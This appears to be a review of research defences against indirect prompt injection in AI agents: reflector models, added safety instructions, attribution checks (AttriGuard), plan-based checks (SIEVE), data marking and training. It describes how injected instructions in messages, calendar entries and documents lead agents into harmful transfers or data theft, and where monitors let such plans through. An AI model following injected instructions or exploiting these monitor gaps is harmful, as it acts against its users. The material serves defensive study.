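If a ReAct agent usually does what its thought proposes, the natural place to stop an attack is between the thought and the action. Nakash and colleagues built three defences that work at this point. In each, either the agent or a second model judges the thought the agent writes after receiving a result from an outside tool, because that is when an attacker's instructions can first enter its plans. If the judgement is unfavourable, the system can warn the user, ask for confirmation or stop the action.

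The lightest defence adds one sentence to the agent's prompt, telling it to evaluate the safety of each thought and reflect on whether its actions could harm the user. The agent checks itself, so this adds little overhead. Nakash and colleagues called this defence "self reflection" in their preprint and renamed it "prompt enhancement" in the NAACL version.

The other two defences use a reflector, a separate model that reads the thought and answers yes or no with a short explanation. The hesitation reflector, which runs on Llama-3.1-70B, checks only whether the thought shows hesitation or reluctance. The idea came from agents that voiced doubts but carried out the attack anyway. The safe reflector decides whether it is safe or appropriate to proceed, and its prompt tells it to refuse if the thought shows hesitation or the request looks unusual.

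The team tested all three against baseline injection and against a familiar calculator request placed first and carried out first.

| Defence | Mixtral-8x7B | Llama-3.1-70B | Llama-3-70B | GPT-4o-mini | Mean | Mean, baseline injection | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.8 | 96.0 | 93.9 | 65.5 | 81.8 | 41.9 | – |
| Added instruction | 74.5 | 93.9 | 89.2 | 63.6 | 80.3 | 37.6 | 0 |
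| Hesitation reflector | 67.4 | 85.6 | 64.3 | 62.0 | 69.8 | 34.3 | 0 |
| Safe reflector | 8.6 | 12.7 | 2.8 | 2.0 | 6.5 | 3.9 | 16 |

*Direct harm cases. Attack success rate with the calculator request unless marked otherwise, % of valid outputs. False alarms, % of 1,000 harmless thoughts.*

Only the safe reflector stopped most attacks. It also cut the advantage that the harmless request gave the attacker from about 40 points to under 3. In the data theft cases, it lowered the mean success rate of the calculator attack from 80.2% to 6.3%, while the hesitation reflector left it at 73.3% and the added instruction left it at 75.9%. Since the safe reflector reads only the thought, the thoughts behind most successful attacks must have contained something visibly odd. That fits the team's view that the attack works through the thought, although the odd part could sometimes have been the harmless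 calculation.

### The added instruction

Telling the agent to reflect made almost no difference to the calculator attack. Against baseline injection, it lowered the success rate by 3 to 9 points in three models but raised GPT-4o-mini's from 9.3% to 11.6%. That rise is about 11 more successes in 510 cases, which could be chance.

Even the small average benefit depends on leaving out invalid outputs. With the added instruction, Llama-3.1 produced valid outputs in 83.3% of baseline cases, up from 51.2%. Among all its outputs, the attack's success rate therefore rose from about 36% to 52%. Across the four models, the mean rose from 27% to 29%. The instruction seems to have made Llama-3.1 better at following the format, and so more able to carry out the attack.

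The agents already had a long list of safety rules, so one more sentence added little. Prompts worked better in *INFUSE* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026), which tested agents that work through a command line. On a subset of cases where attacks were especially successful, stronger safety instructions cut the mean attack success rate from 58.2% to 14.3%, though the harm to the agents' ordinary work varied by model. The models, tasks and wording all differed from IBM's, so it is hard to say which of them explains the better result.

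Better reasoning might also help. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) describes a yes-or-no check in which the model decides whether a retrieved email contains an injection. The paper predicts that such checks will improve as models get better at reasoning before they answer.

Another option is to train the agent to reflect. In their preprint, Nakash and colleagues planned future work on fine-tuning agents with examples of harmful behaviour so that they would learn to reject it. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) did something similar in *Self-Reflection Fine-Tuning*. They inserted malicious instructions into records of successful agent runs and sampled what the agent would do next. A stronger model then wrote a reflection that restated the user's goal, pointed out the injection and explained why the correct action was better than the agent's own attempts.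 They trained the agent to produce this reflection followed by the correct action.

On AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office, banking, travel and messaging tasks, this training cut the attack success rate from 7.6% to 1.3% for Llama-3.1-8B and from 17.0% to 1.1% for Qwen3-8B. Training can evidently teach an agent to use its thought as a safety check, although a one-sentence instruction to do so achieves little.

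### Confident harmful plans

The hesitation reflector cut the calculator attack's mean success rate by 12 points, mostly because of a drop of about 30 points on Llama-3. On the other three models, the rate fell by 4 to 10 points. The reflector can catch an attack only when the agent hesitates, so it misses cases where the agent has accepted the attacker's request as part of its task.

The reflector passes a harmful plan if the agent states it confidently, as one of the four worked examples in its prompt shows. In that example, the agent finds a text message asking for a calculation and a change to a security policy, and plans to do both in that order. The example's correct answer is that the thought shows no hesitation, because the plan is straightforward.

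### What a 16% false-alarm rate means

To measure false alarms, the team had GPT-4o write 1,000 harmless thoughts, and the safe reflector objected to 16% of them. That rate is per thought, and a single task may involve many. If false alarms were independent, a harmless task with *n* checked thoughts would be interrupted at least once with probability 1 − 0.84ⁿ, which is about 58% for five thoughts and 83% for ten.

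In practice, false alarms probably cluster in certain kinds of task, so more tasks would run uninterrupted, but the others would be interrupted repeatedly. Nakash and colleagues worry about alert fatigue, where people who see too many needless warnings may stop reading them and approve a real attack.

The hesitation reflector raised no false alarms, though its true false-alarm rate on thoughts like these could be as high as about 0.3%. The 0% for the added instruction means little, because that defence has no separate judge to raise an alarm.

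### Problems with the test

The harmless thoughts came from GPT-4o, not from real agent runs, and may not be representative. GPT-4o was told to state a user's request and name a tool that would fulfil it. An agent thinks like this at the start of a task, but the defences check thoughts that come after a tool result. By then the agent may have encountered a missing file, conflicting search results or an email containing a request to the user. Its thoughts are then more likely to sound hesitant or unusual, so both reflectors could raise more false alarms in practice than in this test.

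The reflectors also receive the thought without the user's request. A plan to transfer $500 is fine if the user asked the agent to pay a bill, but harmful if the idea came from a stranger's text. One of the safe reflector's worked examples rejects a $500 transfer found in a calendar entry for a doctor's appointment, partly because nothing indicates that the user asked for it. Without the request, a reflector can't reliably check whether the user asked for an action. If the agent mistakes the attacker's request for the user's and states this in its thought, the reflector can't detect the error.

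The worked examples closely resemble the test. All four in the hesitation reflector's prompt involve a calculation, as the attack does, and several of the six in the safe reflector's prompt involve the same sorts of tools and requests as InjecAgent. The safe reflector might do worse against attacks that look less like its examples. One example may also encourage false alarms, because an agent puzzled by an odd task description decides to repeat a harmless search, and the answer given as correct is to stop it.

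The team did not test the reflectors against planted thoughts, reasoning that harmful thoughts inherently trigger a response. This is plausible for the safe reflector but not for the hesitation reflector. The thought the team planted in its earlier experiment stated the harmful plan and expressed no doubt, so the hesitation reflector would probably have let it through. The missing test matters more now that Illendula and colleagues have shown that attackers can sometimes use a document to get imitation thoughts into an agent.

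Nakash and colleagues checked whether their results depended on the wording of the prompts by having GPT-4o produce ten variations of each reflector's prompt, with small changes in vocabulary and structure. The attack success rate had a standard deviation of 5.24 across the hesitation prompts and 6.37 across the safe ones. Wording therefore can't explain the gap of about 63 points between the two reflectors, but it could still matter a great deal for the safe reflector, whose mean success rate was only 6.5%. The team does not give the average or the worst result among the variations.

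The paper describes its defences as preliminary and says that addressing false alarms needs more work, especially in complex real-world systems. It presents the three versions as a choice between security and convenience.

### Asking what caused the action

Some newer defences check whether the user's task or outside text caused the agent to propose a tool call. *AttriGuard* (He, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) argues that an agent's own explanation is poor evidence of the cause, because a compromised agent can produce a convincing justification for a harmful action. This objection applies to any defence that relies on reading the agent's thoughts.

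When the agent proposes a tool call, AttriGuard runs the agent again with the same user request and the same past actions, but with the outside text rewritten. The rewriting keeps the facts and weakens anything that works as a command, for example by turning an order into a third-person statement. If the agent still proposes an equivalent call, AttriGuard allows the original one. Otherwise it blocks the call and tells the agent to return to the user's task. An agent asked to pay a bill should still propose the payment after the rewriting, but should no longer propose a transfer that only an injected instruction called for.

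He and colleagues define the "control effect" of the outside text on a call *c* as log *p*(*c*) − log *p*₀(*c*), where *p*(*c*) is the probability that the agent proposes the call after reading the original text, and *p*₀(*c*) is the probability that it would do so if the text could supply facts but have no other influence. Developers using commercial models often can't see these probabilities, so the second run is a rough substitute.

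Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *SIEVE*, compare each action with a plan. Before the agent reads any outside text, a model uses the user's request to map out the expected tool calls and where their inputs should come from. If the user asks for a $50 transfer, for instance, the amount must be 50. Ordinary code approves calls that match the plan exactly. The rest go to a second stage, which gives each call a score:

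*S* = 0.7*C* + 0.1*R* + 0.1*P* + 0.1(1 − *K*)

*C* is a model's estimate of how necessary the call is for the user's task. *R* measures how closely the agent's stated reason matches the request, *P* is the reliability of the source, and *K* is the risk of the tool. A score of 0.8 or more lets the call through, 0.5 or less blocks it, and anything in between prompts a question to the user. Because the code handles the easy cases, the second stage ran 2.05 times per task instead of the 3.60 needed to check every monitored action, and the agent completed just as many tasks.

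| Defence and benchmark | Agent's model | Attack success, without → with defence | Tasks completed when not attacked, without → with defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| AttriGuard, AgentDojo | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 16.9 → 0 | 57.6 → 67.4 |
| AttriGuard, AgentDojo | Llama-3.3-70B | 15.5 → 0 | 59.8 → 54.4 |
| SIEVE, AgentDojo | DeepSeek-V3.1 | 12.0 → 0.3 | 89.7 → 87.6 |
| SIEVE, AgentLure | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 33.1 → 5.9 | 100 → 97.5 |

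*All figures in %. In AgentLure, the agent must work out what to do from outside text.*

These figures are not directly comparable with IBM's, which come from older models and a different benchmark. Neither team tested a distractor. In principle, a calculation the user never asked for and the transfer that follows it should each fail both checks.

Both teams measured the defence's effect on complete tasks, which the IBM team did not. The changes with AttriGuard were small in absolute terms. Out of 92 tasks, Gemini completed nine more and Llama five fewer. The agent takes about three times as long to run with AttriGuard. Like the safe reflector, AttriGuard has difficulty with long tasks because every legitimate call has to pass. On travel tasks, which can take up to 18 tool calls, Llama's completion rate fell by roughly 20%.

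AttriGuard was less effective on a second benchmark, where it reduced the mean attack success rate against GPT-4.1-mini only from 87.9% to 40.4%. He et al. attribute most of the remaining successful attacks to cases in which the user had asked for the sensitive action.

Neither defence works when the user asks the agent to do whatever an outside text says. He et al. excluded such cases from their AgentDojo tests. Liang et al. kept them, and all 19 attacks that got past SIEVE on AgentLure were of this kind. In one, the user asked the agent to follow the action item in a calendar event, but an attacker had replaced that item with an instruction to share a budget file. The user had authorised whatever the event said, and the agent had no information showing that the text had changed.

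Later work, including He and colleagues' own tests, has found many injection defences much weaker against attackers who adapt to them.

### Marking outside text as data

Nakash and colleagues also suggest marking outside text so that the agent treats it as data and not as a command, much as programmers prevent injection attacks on databases. They did not test this. David C rejects the comparison with databases but cites Microsoft research in which marking made injection harder.

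Recent tests of Microsoft's method, Spotlighting, are discouraging. In AgentDojo tests by He and colleagues, the mean attack success rate rose from 16.9% to 18.3% with Gemini and fell from 15.5% to 14.1% with Llama. Liang and colleagues measured 12.4% with Spotlighting's marks and 12.0% without them. These results fit Ye and colleagues' finding that models judge the source of a text more by its style than by its labels.

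Marking works better when developers also train the model to respect the marks. He et al. tested Meta SecAlign, a version of Llama-3.3-70B trained this way. Their two most effective attacks succeeded against it 0.8% of the time, compared with 22.1% and 18.8% for the ordinary model. Meta SecAlign also completed more tasks, 78.3% against 59.8%, apparently because it made fewer formatting errors in its tool calls. StruQ, an earlier training method of this kind, stopped the same two attacks on a smaller Llama model but halved the share of tasks the model completed.

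David C recommends limiting the damage a misled agent can do. Ordinary code should restrict the agent's actions, and an agent reading a stranger's text should have no more privileges than the stranger. Under that rule, an agent reading a public GitHub issue could not send anyone the administrator's credentials, whatever its thoughts contained.
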